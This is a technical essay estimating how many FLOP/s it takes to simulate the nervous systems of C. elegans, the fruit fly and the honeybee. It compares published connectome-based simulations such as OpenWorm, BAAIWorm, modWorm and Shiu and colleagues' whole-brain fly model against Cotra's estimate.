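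One update per second is too slow for most graded signals. Updating 7,000 synapses 100 times a second, at 2 FLOPs per update, takes 1.4e6 FLOP/s. The rate of 100 is a round number between the minimum for a slow worm neuron (6 updates per second if its signals reach 3 Hz) and the minimum for a fast one (140 if they reach 70 Hz).

A fuller budget at those two rates includes the neurons and the 890 gap junctions. A gap junction takes four FLOPs per update. The program subtracts one neuron's voltage from the other's, multiplies by the junction's conductance, adds the resulting current to one neuron and subtracts it from the other. Allowing 10 FLOPs per neuron update in the low case and 120 (the Hodgkin-Huxley figure) in the high case gives:

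low: (6,393 × 2 + 890 × 4 + 302 × 10) × 6 = 1.2e5 FLOP/s

high: (6,393 × 2 + 890 × 4 + 302 × 120) × 140 = 7.4e6 FLOP/s

The high case is probably too low, because it assumes 7-millisecond steps and Hodgkin-Huxley equations normally need much shorter ones. Excluding synapses, simulating 302 neurons at the usual rates takes 3.9e6 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model and 3.6e8 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

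### OpenWorm's equations and many-compartment models

OpenWorm publishes its equations, so we can count the arithmetic in a model that people run. OpenWorm's *DD001* (2026) gives each neuron a leak, two kinds of potassium channel and one kind of calcium channel. Four variables track how far the channels are open, and two more track the voltage and the calcium concentration. This is slightly more complex than a standard Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, so 150 FLOPs per update is a fair guess. Each connection has its own variable, which rises when the sender's voltage rises and decays otherwise, and needs about ten FLOPs per update.

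The model advances in steps of 0.05 milliseconds, or 20,000 per second. With Varshney's counts, the neurons take 9.1e8 FLOP/s, the 2,194 connections 4.4e8 and the gap junctions 7e7, for a total of 1.4e9 FLOP/s. The 95 muscle cells would add about 3e8 if each takes as much arithmetic as a neuron.

This is nearly 200 times the high case above, mostly because of the short time step. The channels are part of the reason the model needs short steps. If all its slow potassium channels were open, a neuron's voltage would settle with a time constant of a third of a millisecond. But OpenWorm borrowed its channel properties from a model of the worm's muscle, because few measurements from neurons existed, so it is not clear that simulating the worm's neurons requires such short steps.

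All of these budgets treat a neuron as a single point. OpenWorm's *DD027* (2026) argues that this simplification fails for some cells. In the interneuron RIA, calcium rises and falls separately in different stretches of the fibre, and the pattern encodes the direction of head movement. The document's other example, AWA, which fires spikes, is weaker evidence because a single-compartment model with suitable channels can spike too.

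Zhao and colleagues' 2024 worm model, BAAIWorm, uses compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. A neuron with 200 micrometres of fibre needs at least 100 such compartments. If all 302 neurons were that size, a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every compartment would take 3.6e10 FLOP/s. Including all 14 channel types might take six times as much arithmetic, or about 2e11 FLOP/s.

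| Budget for the whole worm | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP per synapse per second | 7,000 × 1 | 7e3 |
| Minimum updates for 3 Hz signals | low case above | 1.2e5 |
| Synapses only, 100 updates per second | 7,000 × 100 × 2 | 1.4e6 |
| Izhikevich neurons, no synapses | 302 × 13,000 | 3.9e6 |
| Minimum updates for 70 Hz signals | high case above | 7.4e6 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, no synapses | 302 × 1.2 million | 3.6e8 |
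| OpenWorm's default equations | neurons, connections and gap junctions | 1.4e9 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 100 compartments per neuron | 30,200 × 1.2 million | 3.6e10 |
| The same with 14 channel types | six times as much | 2e11 |

The estimates in the last two rows would be much lower if only a few cells needed multiple compartments. Giving each of the two RIA neurons ten compartments and every other neuron one would raise the Hodgkin-Huxley figure by only 6%.

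A reasonable range for simulating the worm's fast signals with one compartment per neuron is therefore 1e5 to 1e9 FLOP/s. The lower half applies if the signals are slow and simple neuron equations are enough.

### What 1e4 FLOP/s would require

Cotra's figure of 1e4 FLOP/s falls below this range. If the program used all of it on synapses, at 2 FLOPs per update, it could update each one 0.8 times a second, enough for signals up to 0.4 Hz. Crawling is faster. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, found that their simulated worm matched real crawling postures best when the wave passing down its body had a period of about two seconds, or 0.5 Hz. Storing one weight per connection would allow 2.3 updates per second and signals up to 1.1 Hz, enough for crawling but not for the 0.4-second spikes in the neurons that empty the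 gut.

A simulation of the worm's wiring therefore fits within 1e4 only if each connection can be modelled with one weight, nothing important happens faster than about once a second, and the neurons and gap junctions need almost no arithmetic. The other way to defend 1e4 is to argue that a program could produce the worm's behaviour without copying its wiring.

### Simulations of the nervous system and body

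OpenWorm builds its networks with a program called c302. In *c302*, Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) describe four main levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire cells to neurons with many compartments, and say that nobody yet knows which level the worm's behaviour requires. To test forward crawling, they used single-compartment neurons with graded synapses in a circuit of two command neurons, 37 motor neurons and 96 muscle cells. Over five simulated seconds, the circuit produced waves of muscle activity that travelled from head to tail, as in a crawling worm.

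The circuit's rhythm came from regular pulses of current that Gleeson and colleagues fed into the first motor neurons, on the hypothesis that a pattern generator elsewhere in the worm supplies them. They also gave every synapse the same strength. The test shows that a small part of the wiring can pass a wave along the body, which is a much simpler task than deciding when to crawl.

OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the project now simulates crawling with all 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a body of about 100,000 particles. In a description of its current system, the project reports that the simulated movement is within 15% of real worms' on speed, wavelength and frequency. But the same description refers to simulations of 15 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of one crawling wave, and the 2026 specification lists some of the scripts for comparing simulated and real movement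 as possibly still to be written. The reported match is therefore weak evidence that the full network crawls like a worm.

BAAIWorm has the most detailed neurons of these models. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it includes 136 of the 302 neurons and connects them to a simulated body and surroundings, so the worm's movements change what it senses. Zhao and colleagues checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and set the other neurons' parameters by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium imaging. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' fibres, the network's activity broke down and the worm no longer moved forward properly.

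That result shows that BAAIWorm depends on its fibres, but not that every worm model must depend on them. Zhao and colleagues tuned the network with the fibres in place, so removing them would probably disrupt it even if a network tuned without them could do the same job.

Kim and colleagues used much simpler neurons in their model, modWorm. It has 279 single-compartment neurons with graded synapses and gap junctions, joined to muscles and a flexible two-dimensional body. The voltage equation inside each neuron is linear. They did not fit the basic version to any behaviour. Injecting constant current into neurons known to affect movement made the simulated worm crawl forwards or backwards, and a well-timed extra stimulus made it turn or back away.

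Kim and colleagues also tested how much the nervous system contributes to movement. They pushed the simulated body with a travelling wave of force, which alone produced postures about 20% different from those of real worms. They then calculated the neural activity the wave would cause, ran it through the simulated nervous system and used the output to drive the muscles. The error fell to 4.6% for forward crawling and 3.6% for backward crawling, within the variation among real worms. This is good evidence that the wiring shapes the movement, although the wave came from outside the simulated nervous system.

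modWorm takes roughly 20,000 FLOPs per step, or 2e7 FLOP/s at 1 millisecond per step. That is thousands of times less than BAAIWorm probably needs, yet modWorm produces more kinds of movement. BAAIWorm steers by what it senses, which modWorm's main tests did not require. These results don't show how many FLOP/s a worm needs, but simulating neurons in more detail has not so far produced a wider range of behaviour.

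Step length can greatly change the estimate, even with the simplest neurons. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) describes a simulation of all 302 neurons on Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed for spiking networks. The simulation used integrate-and-fire cells, 3,119 synapses and steps of 0.02 milliseconds. At about seven operations per update, simulating the neurons takes 1.1e8 operations per second. With 1-millisecond steps, it would take about 2e6.

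Rosen and colleagues stimulated two touch neurons in the worm's tail, and only those two spiked. On the chip, 284 of the 302 neurons never left their resting voltage. If each touch neuron has ten outgoing synapses, about the average for the model, and fires 63 times a second, the synapses receive only about 1,300 spikes per second in total. Updating every synapse at every time step would take 1.6e8 updates per second.

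The chip simulated 300 milliseconds of worm activity in 0.026 seconds. NEURON, a standard simulator, took 31 seconds to simulate the same period on a small Nvidia computer. Both ran integrate-and-fire networks with the same number of steps, so the 1,200-fold difference reflects how well the software and hardware suited the task. Running time is therefore a poor measure of the FLOP/s a model needs.

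The study provides little evidence about real worms because Rosen and colleagues left out the muscles and compared the chip only with the NEURON simulator. OpenWorm itself considers integrate-and-fire cells inappropriate for *C. elegans* and keeps them for testing the wiring.

The table gives rough counts for the neurons in each model. The steps for modWorm and BAAIWorm are assumptions.

| Model | Neurons | Step (ms) | FLOP/s for the neural model | What it reproduced |
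|---|---|---|---|---|
| c302 crawling circuit, Gleeson and colleagues | 39, Hodgkin-Huxley type | 0.05 | 1e8 | Muscle waves of forward crawling, with the rhythm supplied |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136, many compartments | 0.1 | 1e11 | Zigzag movement towards a chemical; correlations between neurons |
| modWorm, Kim and colleagues | 279, linear, graded synapses | 1 | 2e7 | Crawling both ways, turns and avoidance, with chosen neurons stimulated |
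| Loihi 2 network, Rosen and colleagues | 302, integrate-and-fire | 0.02 | 1e8 | Spike times in another simulation |

All but BAAIWorm would run comfortably on an ordinary laptop, given efficient software. *The Virtual Patch Clamp (2019)* described a single-compartment simulator of the worm's nervous system and body that was practical to run on a desktop computer.

### Networks that predict neural activity

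Some researchers train an artificial network to predict neurons' next activity without modelling their biology. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues, in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, combined calcium recordings from 284 worms, some moving freely and others held still or asleep. They trained several kinds of network on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half. Each network received the recorded neurons' activity and predicted it one step, about 0.67 seconds, ahead.

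The simplest prediction, that activity will not change, had an average squared error of 0.03541, only slightly worse than a linear model's 0.03533. Of the more complex networks, only the two recurrent types, which carry information forward from earlier steps, did better than assuming no change. None could generate realistic activity over long periods.

These networks need little computation. One recurrent network with about 363,000 adjustable parameters takes 1.1e6 FLOP/s, assuming two FLOPs per parameter and 1.5 steps per second. This is close to the estimate for 7,000 synapses updated 100 times a second. Half of the network's parameters only convert between the 302 neurons and its internal variables.

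The match with the synapse estimate is a coincidence. The network covers in one large time step what the synapse estimate covers in many small ones, and calcium recordings at this rate don't capture faster signals. A network trained on voltages would have to run more often.

More training data would probably improve the predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues note that doubling the data cut the error of the best-scaling type of network by a factor of 1.57. If that trend continued over a thirtyfold increase in data, which nobody has tested, predicting 180 steps (two minutes) ahead instead of about 20 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

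### Small controllers that crawl

Crawling alone may need far less computation than simulating the whole nervous system. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier model that crawled forwards using simple on-off units as motor neurons. These units controlled a body made of rods, and stretch receptors measured how far each part had bent. A controller with 50 such units, at ten operations per update and 100 updates per second, would take 5e4 FLOP/s. At 20 updates per second it would take 1e4 FLOP/s, the same as Cotra's figure for the whole animal.

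Such a controller gets much of its rhythm from the body. A bend stretches the receptors, the receptors switch the units, and the units bend the next part of the body. A computer simulation has to calculate the body's physics, which the worm itself doesn't need to do. OpenWorm rates the computational demand of its body physics as high and that of its neurons' ion channels as moderate.

Small controllers also tend to be fragile. The on-off model became unstable when its neurons were made slightly more realistic, and it could not reverse or turn. Asterisk reports that an earlier model, from Hiroshima University in 2004, responded to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. The team did not know the real connection strengths, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. A FLOP/s figure from such a controller covers only the behaviour its designers trained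 or built into it.

### Larson's case for detailed neurons, and the reply

Larson, a co-founder of OpenWorm, drew a stronger conclusion from such failures. In discussions with Open Philanthropy in 2019 and 2020, he said that a very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but can't make it switch to crawling backwards without being retrained. Even after retraining, the modeller has no grounds to think that the simulated worm reverses as often as a real one, or for the same reasons.

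His experience at OpenWorm makes him doubt that very simple neuron models, including the units in ordinary artificial networks, will be enough. Evolution has equipped the worm for a very wide range of conditions, and any of its intricate cell biology might matter in some of them. He would start with as much detail as seems necessary, confirm that the model behaves like a worm across many conditions, and only then remove parts. Until someone has done this, he would use the most conservative estimate of the computation, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to simplify.

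Part of this argument has weakened since 2020. Kim and colleagues' model crawls forwards and backwards without retraining, even though its neurons are simpler than the ones Larson prefers. The inability to reverse was therefore a defect of particular small networks. But Kim and colleagues choose which neurons to stimulate, so their model doesn't show that a simple network would reverse when a real worm would.

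Larson also wants more than matching behaviour, since OpenWorm aims for a model whose internal activity corresponds to measurements from the real nervous system. A program could do everything the worm does without meeting that aim, so his argument supports a high estimate for simulating the nervous system better than a high estimate for matching the worm's behaviour. When Carlsmith asked about small artificial networks that learn to run and wrestle, Larson granted that the worm's 302 neurons might not do a very large amount of computation that matters for behaviour.

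A different explanation for the failures is that nobody has collected the data the models need. Haspel and colleagues argue that experimenters have mostly recorded which neurons are active together, whereas a simulation requires data on how each neuron responds to its inputs. They propose measuring these responses by stimulating neurons one at a time and in combination while recording all the others. The responses cannot be derived from the wiring diagram because it does not give the strength or timing of the connections.

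Existing measurements leave large gaps. Until recently, researchers measured a neuron's electrical properties mainly by attaching an electrode to it, and Asterisk reports that they could practically measure only about three neurons at once. One of the larger imaging studies recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for around 1,000 minutes in total, with less than two measurements per second. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no large dataset covering 90% of the worm's neurons. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also describes existing datasets as too small for models of the whole worm. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, which makes it harder to combine data from different animals.

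More detailed neuron models make this problem worse. With 14 types of channel, a model of 302 neurons has more than 4,000 channel densities to set, even if each density is uniform within a cell. Zhao and colleagues had suitable recordings for five neurons. OpenWorm's default model avoids this by giving all 302 neurons identical channels, although real neurons certainly differ in their channels.

The limits of current computers are a much less convincing explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that ordinary consumer hardware can easily simulate the worm, and even the 2e11 FLOP/s estimated for many-compartment neurons is within reach of a single graphics card. In February 2026, OpenWorm rejected many-compartment models of all 302 neurons as computationally prohibitive and noted that the shapes of some neurons were unknown, but it proposed building such models ten days later. The computational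 objection makes some sense if the software is as slow as NEURON was for Rosen and colleagues, or if a team has to run the model thousands of times to fit its parameters. Even so, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the right parameters, which better measurements would reduce.

The lack of measurements explains why the simulations fall short, but it doesn't refute Larson. The simulations could fit poorly because a simple model has the wrong parameters or because the model is too simple, and current data can't show which.

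Haspel and colleagues add that many different combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. This makes it harder to infer the worm's real properties from its movements, but it somewhat favours a behaviour-matching figure, because a program could succeed in many ways and some may need little arithmetic. A fair test would fit a simple and a detailed model to the same recordings, then compare how well they predict the responses to stimulating neurons that were not stimulated in those recordings. If the simple model did as well, most of the computation above about 1e7 FLOP/s would be unnecessary for those responses.

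### How well C. elegans represents other nematodes

Cotra applies the figure for one laboratory species to all 1e21 nematodes. Neuron counts seem to vary little among the nematodes that anatomists have examined closely. *C. elegans* males have 385 neurons, and *Ascaris suum*, a pig parasite that can grow to about 30 centimetres, has 298. But detailed counts exist for only a handful of the more than 20,000 described species.

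*Ascaris* also shows why a many-compartment estimate can mislead. It is about 300 times as long as *C. elegans*, so dividing its fibres into 2-micrometre compartments would raise the estimate from 2e11 to about 6e13 FLOP/s, although it has no more neurons than *C. elegans*. Thicker fibres allow longer compartments, which would make the increase smaller, but most of it would still come from fibre length rather than richer behaviour.

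A newly hatched *C. elegans* has only about a sixth as many synapses in its brain as an adult, so an estimate based on synapse count would be about six times lower, while one dominated by neuron models would hardly change. Wild nematodes often live in soil cooler than the laboratory's 20 °C. If their signals slow by the same factor as the crab stomach rhythm, a worm at 10 °C would need 2.4 times fewer updates per second than one at 20 °C.

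A synapse-based estimate could be about 15 times lower for a young worm in the cold. This would bring the low case of 1.2e5 FLOP/s, which comes mostly from synapses, close to Cotra's 1e4. Simulating the same worm with OpenWorm's default equations and fixed time steps would still take around 1e9 FLOP/s.

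## Worked estimates for the fruit fly and the honeybee

Several groups have built working simulations from the fruit fly's connectome, so an estimate for the fly can be compared with them. No connectome is available for the honeybee, and much of its estimate has to rely on figures from the fly.

### The fly by events and by time steps

A simple event-based estimate multiplies 50 million synapses by 1 to 10 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. This gives 5e7 to 5e10 FLOP/s.

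Two of these inputs need adjusting. The brain's full synapse count is about 130 million, and ten spikes per second is probably too high. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from a resting fly brain's oxygen consumption that it makes about 5.1e12 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each second. If each spike uses 9 million molecules and there are 140,000 neurons, the average neuron can fire at most about 4 times a second, with nothing left for synapses or for maintaining the resting voltage. The figure of 9 million comes from a calculation for the blowfly, a larger insect, so the limit could be somewhat higher in a fruit fly. With 130 million synapses and 1 to 4 spikes per second, the range becomes 1.3e8 to 5.2e10 FLOP/s.

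A program that stores one weight per connection needs less computation than one that handles each synapse separately. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) reduces 50 million synapses to 15 million connections this way. If each connection carries one spike per second and each spike takes one FLOP, the total is 1.5e7 FLOP/s.

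The time-step estimate for 139,255 neurons, excluding synapses, is 1.8e9 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model and 1.7e11 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Updating 130 million synapses every millisecond, at one FLOP each, would add 1.3e11 FLOP/s, about 70 times the Izhikevich figure. If synapses are updated only when spikes arrive, and each neuron fires once per second, they would add 7% to the Izhikevich figure.

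### The optic lobes

These event-based figures assume that every neuron spikes, but many neurons in the early visual system don't. The optic lobes contain about 77,500 of the brain's neurons and 41% of its synapses, so how their activity is counted has a large effect on the total.

The table uses 144 updates per second, the minimum rate for a fruit fly photoreceptor, for every synapse in the optic lobes, and keeps the rest of the brain at one spike per second. It counts two FLOPs for each of these synaptic updates and ten for each update of a graded neuron.

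| Budget | Optic lobes | Rest of the brain | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses only, all neurons spiking | 5.3e7 | 7.7e7 | 1.3e8 |
| Synapses only, optic lobes graded | 1.5e10 | 7.7e7 | 1.5e10 |
| Izhikevich neurons and synapses, all spiking | 1.1e9 | 8.8e8 | 1.9e9 |
| The same, but with graded optic lobes | 1.5e10 | 8.8e8 | 1.6e10 |

Treating optic lobe neurons as graded raises the synapse-only total more than a hundredfold and the total with Izhikevich neurons about eightfold. It would hardly change the total with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which is already ten times larger. The graded figure is probably too high, because some optic lobe neurons spike and others are slower than photoreceptors. Storing one weight per connection instead of one per synapse would reduce that figure to about 5e9 FLOP/s, using Wang and colleagues' average of 3.3 synapses per connection.

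Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a graded model of this kind. It covers the pathways that detect motion in one eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage V follows

τ × dV/dt = −V + (sum of weighted inputs) + resting voltage + light input,

where τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Only photoreceptors receive the light input. A neuron passes on nothing when its voltage is below zero and a signal proportional to the voltage when it is above. One step takes about 3.3 million FLOPs, nearly all of them for connections.

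Lappalainen and colleagues did not know the time constants, the resting voltages or the strength of a synapse, so they trained the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. Neurons of the same type shared parameters, which left 734 to learn. They trained the network without neural recordings, then compared its simulated activity with the results of 26 published studies.

Taken together, the ten best of the 50 trained networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. They also identified the neurons known to respond to motion in particular directions. Networks with the correct wiring but random settings predicted the light and dark preferences correctly but did poorly on direction. Some trained networks also predicted the wrong preferred direction but performed the task almost as well.

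During training the network advanced in steps of 20 milliseconds, which takes 1.6e8 FLOP/s. Shorter steps brought no clear improvement, but the film had only 24 frames a second, so it held no information about changes faster than 12 Hz, and flies see much faster changes than that. At the 5-millisecond steps used for many of the tests, the network takes 6.6e8 FLOP/s, or 1.3e9 for two eyes. This is about a tenth of the graded estimate in the table, mainly because the model has far fewer connections than the optic lobes have synapses.

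The same study gives a rare comparison with an ordinary artificial network. Lappalainen and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to see how low the error on the task could go. It has 414,666 adjustable parameters and applies nearly all of them at each of 721 points in the image, so it takes about 6e8 FLOPs per frame, or 1.4e10 FLOP/s at 24 frames per second. The fly network needs a small decoder to turn its activity into an estimate of motion, and the decoder takes at least 5e8 FLOP/s, more than the simulated neurons do at 20-millisecond steps. Even with the decoder, the fly network uses about a twentieth as much computation as the convolutional network. This shows that a program that doesn't follow the biology won't necessarily need fewer FLOPs, but not that the fly's wiring detects motion with the least possible computation, because nobody tried to make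 either network as small as possible.

### A whole brain of integrate-and-fire neurons

The most widely used simulation of the entire brain takes the opposite approach and treats every neuron as a spiking one. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, each with a voltage v, measured from its resting level, and a synaptic input g:

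dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms.

When a neuron spikes, g in each receiving neuron rises 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between the two, or falls by that amount if the sender is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, then resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Because v follows g slowly, a spike through one excitatory synapse raises v by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs input from roughly 160 synapses at nearly the same time to fire.

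These equations weaken the case for counting 100 FLOPs per spike. Much of that figure was meant to cover the gradual rise and fall of a synapse's effect. Here all the synapses onto a neuron share one time course, so each arriving spike requires one addition to g, and the decay of g requires one multiplication per neuron per step. A higher count per spike makes sense only if synapses differ in their timing or change with recent use.

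Each step takes about seven operations per neuron: four to update v, one to reduce g, and two comparisons to check the firing threshold and the silent period. With 127,400 neurons and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second, the model takes 127,400 × 7 × 10,000 = about 8.9e9 FLOP/s.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real wiring.

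The model agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions. Most of these predictions came from a single screen of 106 cell types, few of which had any effect, so high accuracy was easier to achieve. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. It was right for about 95% of the cell types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 87%. Without the screen, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one adjusted number, and its correct predictions included new findings, such as a class of taste neurons that suppresses feeding.

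The failures follow from what the model leaves out. No simulated neuron fires unless something stimulates it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron in a quiet brain has no effect. The model's predictions were wrong for two inhibitory cell types and for a third type that probably releases peptides. The model also has no gap junctions or graded (non-spiking) neurons. Vision would be a much harder test than feeding or grooming, which suit the model because they begin with spiking sensory neurons and follow short paths to the output.

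Later work suggests that the results depend somewhat on how the modeller prepares the wiring data. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) applied the same equations to a newer version of the map, but set a minimum number of synapses per connection and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell centre. It fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the original study, partly reproduced 3 and did not reproduce 2.

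### What the whole-brain model takes to run

Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of sugar tasting in Brian 2, a standard simulator for spiking networks. Wang and colleagues ran the same experiment in 4.4 seconds in Brian 2 and in 0.054 seconds on 12 Loihi 2 chips.

To measure how the workload grows with activity, Wang and colleagues also made every neuron fire at random at a chosen background rate, with the synapses too weak to affect the result. The table shows some of their running times for one simulated second and the number of spikes arriving at the 15 million connections.

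| Average firing rate | Arriving spikes per second | Brian 2 | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 1.5e6 | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 0.012 s |
| 0.5 | 7.5e6 | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 0.096 s |
| 5 | 7.5e7 | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 0.76 s |
| 40 | 6e8 | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 4.8 s |

As the firing rate rose from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second, the running time increased by 38% in Brian 2 and about thirtyfold on Loihi 2 with the shorter steps. Both run the same model, but the running time in Brian 2 behaves much like a time-step budget and the running time on Loihi 2 like an event-based one. At high firing rates, making the steps ten times longer hardly reduced the running time on Loihi 2, because it spent most of that time delivering spikes.

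The longer steps reduce the arithmetic for the neurons to about 1e9 FLOP/s, and they left average firing rates broadly similar in the sugar experiment. Wang and colleagues did not compare the timing of individual spikes, so a behaviour that depends on precise timing might still need the shorter steps. They also stored the weights as 9-bit whole numbers. This capped about 1,100 of the largest weights and slightly changed the firing rates of some neurons, which suggests that the model needs little numerical precision.

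Memory was a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. One neuron receives 10,356 connections, too many for the small memory beside each of the chip's cores. Wang and colleagues stored inputs with the same weight together, which cut the largest list from 10,356 entries to 165. This works only if weights stay fixed. If the simulated fly learned, connections that started with equal weights would come to have different ones, and the program would need the longer lists.

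The neuron updates in the sugar experiment take thousands of times as much arithmetic as the synapses, mainly because only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had simulated the whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting rates. The firing rates in these simulations therefore can't be used to choose the rate for an event-based estimate.

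Ordinary hardware can also run the model. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), which describes a hobby project, applies Shiu and colleagues' equations to all 166,700 neurons of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the simulation runs at 0.23 times real time on a desktop processor and 1.46 times real time on an Nvidia RTX 3070 Ti graphics card. Simulating the neurons takes about 1.2e10 FLOPs per simulated second, so the card uses less than a thousandth of its roughly 2e13 FLOP/s capacity.

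### Flies with simulated bodies

A brain model without a body can only be compared with an animal one neuron or reflex at a time. Researchers have built detailed bodies for simulated flies, but at first they controlled them with programs other than brain models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such body, built by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), which has 102 independent joint movements and walks and flies along paths recorded from real flies. An ordinary artificial neural network, trained by trial and error and by imitation, controls it. NeuroMechFly, a project with a similar body, has added Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network so that its fly can follow another fly.

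In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself in a virtual world. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), its movements come from an integrate-and-fire model of 139,255 neurons. That count excludes the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs, so something outside the simulated brain has to turn its output into steps. *The Fly in the Machine* also reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. This appears to be the score for 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues made using a brain model without a body, in which case it doesn't measure how closely the fly's walking matches a real fly's.

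The main criticism in the article is that the simulated fly can't form memories, because its synapses never change. Fixing this need not take much more computation; the difficulty is finding the right learning rule. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* adds learning about odours to the same type of network. The fly has at most about 5,600 Kenyon cells, the cells that store such memories, each with about 200 outgoing synapses. Updating all of those synapses ten times a second, at five FLOPs each, would take about 6e7 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the computation for the neurons.

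After the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games and controlling robots. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations do not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The simulated fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was trained so heavily on one song that it can't play others, and it makes little use of what it sees.

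Training creates a further problem, because a large enough network can learn tasks that have nothing to do with flies. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's wiring, made the strength of each connection adjustable and trained the network to add two-digit numbers. If a trained network can walk, that may likewise be due more to the training than to the wiring. Any controller made by tuning the connectome for a task is therefore weak evidence about what the fly's own brain computes.

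*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) avoids the problem by using Shiu and colleagues' settings unchanged on a map of a female's brain and nerve cord. Its weakness is that the map lacks many synapses. Kenyon cells in this map average 37 outgoing synapses each, compared with about 200 in an earlier map.

The hobby project does close the loop, since motion sensors on a small walking machine feed back into the simulated fly's sense of balance. But a separate program calculates the motion in the camera image and passes it to the fly's motion-detecting neurons, skipping the earlier stages of vision. Another program reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to a speed for each side. The FLOP/s figure for the simulated nervous system excludes both programs' computation.

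None of these simulations reproduces more than a small part of what a fly does, so they don't show how much computation is needed to match its behaviour. A reasonable range for simulating the brain's fast signals with one compartment per neuron is 1e9 to 2e11 FLOP/s. The low end is for integrate-and-fire neurons in 1-millisecond steps with a simple visual system, and the high end is for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Adding the nerve cord raises the neuron count and most of these figures by about 20%.

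### The honeybee

In round numbers, a honeybee has a million neurons and a billion synapses. At 1 to 10 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike at each synapse, the event-based estimate is 1e9 to 1e12 FLOP/s. Simulating a million neurons takes 1.3e10 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model and 1.2e12 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. With the more recent range of 550,000 to 850,000 neurons, these figures fall to about 7e9 to 1.1e10 and 7e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s, respectively.

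The figure of a billion synapses for the honeybee is an estimate, unlike the neuron count, which was measured. The two fly maps give about 930 and 1,900 synapses per neuron, and if bee neurons have as many, the bee has 5e8 to 1.6e9 synapses. Scaling by brain volume gives a higher number. Zanichelli and colleagues put the fly's brain at about 0.04 cubic millimetres, so its 130 million synapses amount to 3.3 billion per cubic millimetre. At that density, a worker bee's brain, with a volume of roughly one cubic millimetre, would have about 3e9 synapses. A billion is a fair middle value, but it could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

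| Input for the honeybee | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 550,000 to 850,000 | Measured in bees, with conflicting results |
| Kenyon cells | 368,000 | Measured in bees |
| Synapses | 5e8 to 3e9 | Extrapolated from fruit flies |
| Optic lobes' share of synapses | 41% | Measured in fruit flies |
| Firing rate of Kenyon cells | 0.025 per second | Measured in locusts |
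| Firing rate of other neurons | 5 per second | Assumed |
| Highest frequency in early vision | 72 to 440 Hz | Measured in fruit flies and houseflies |

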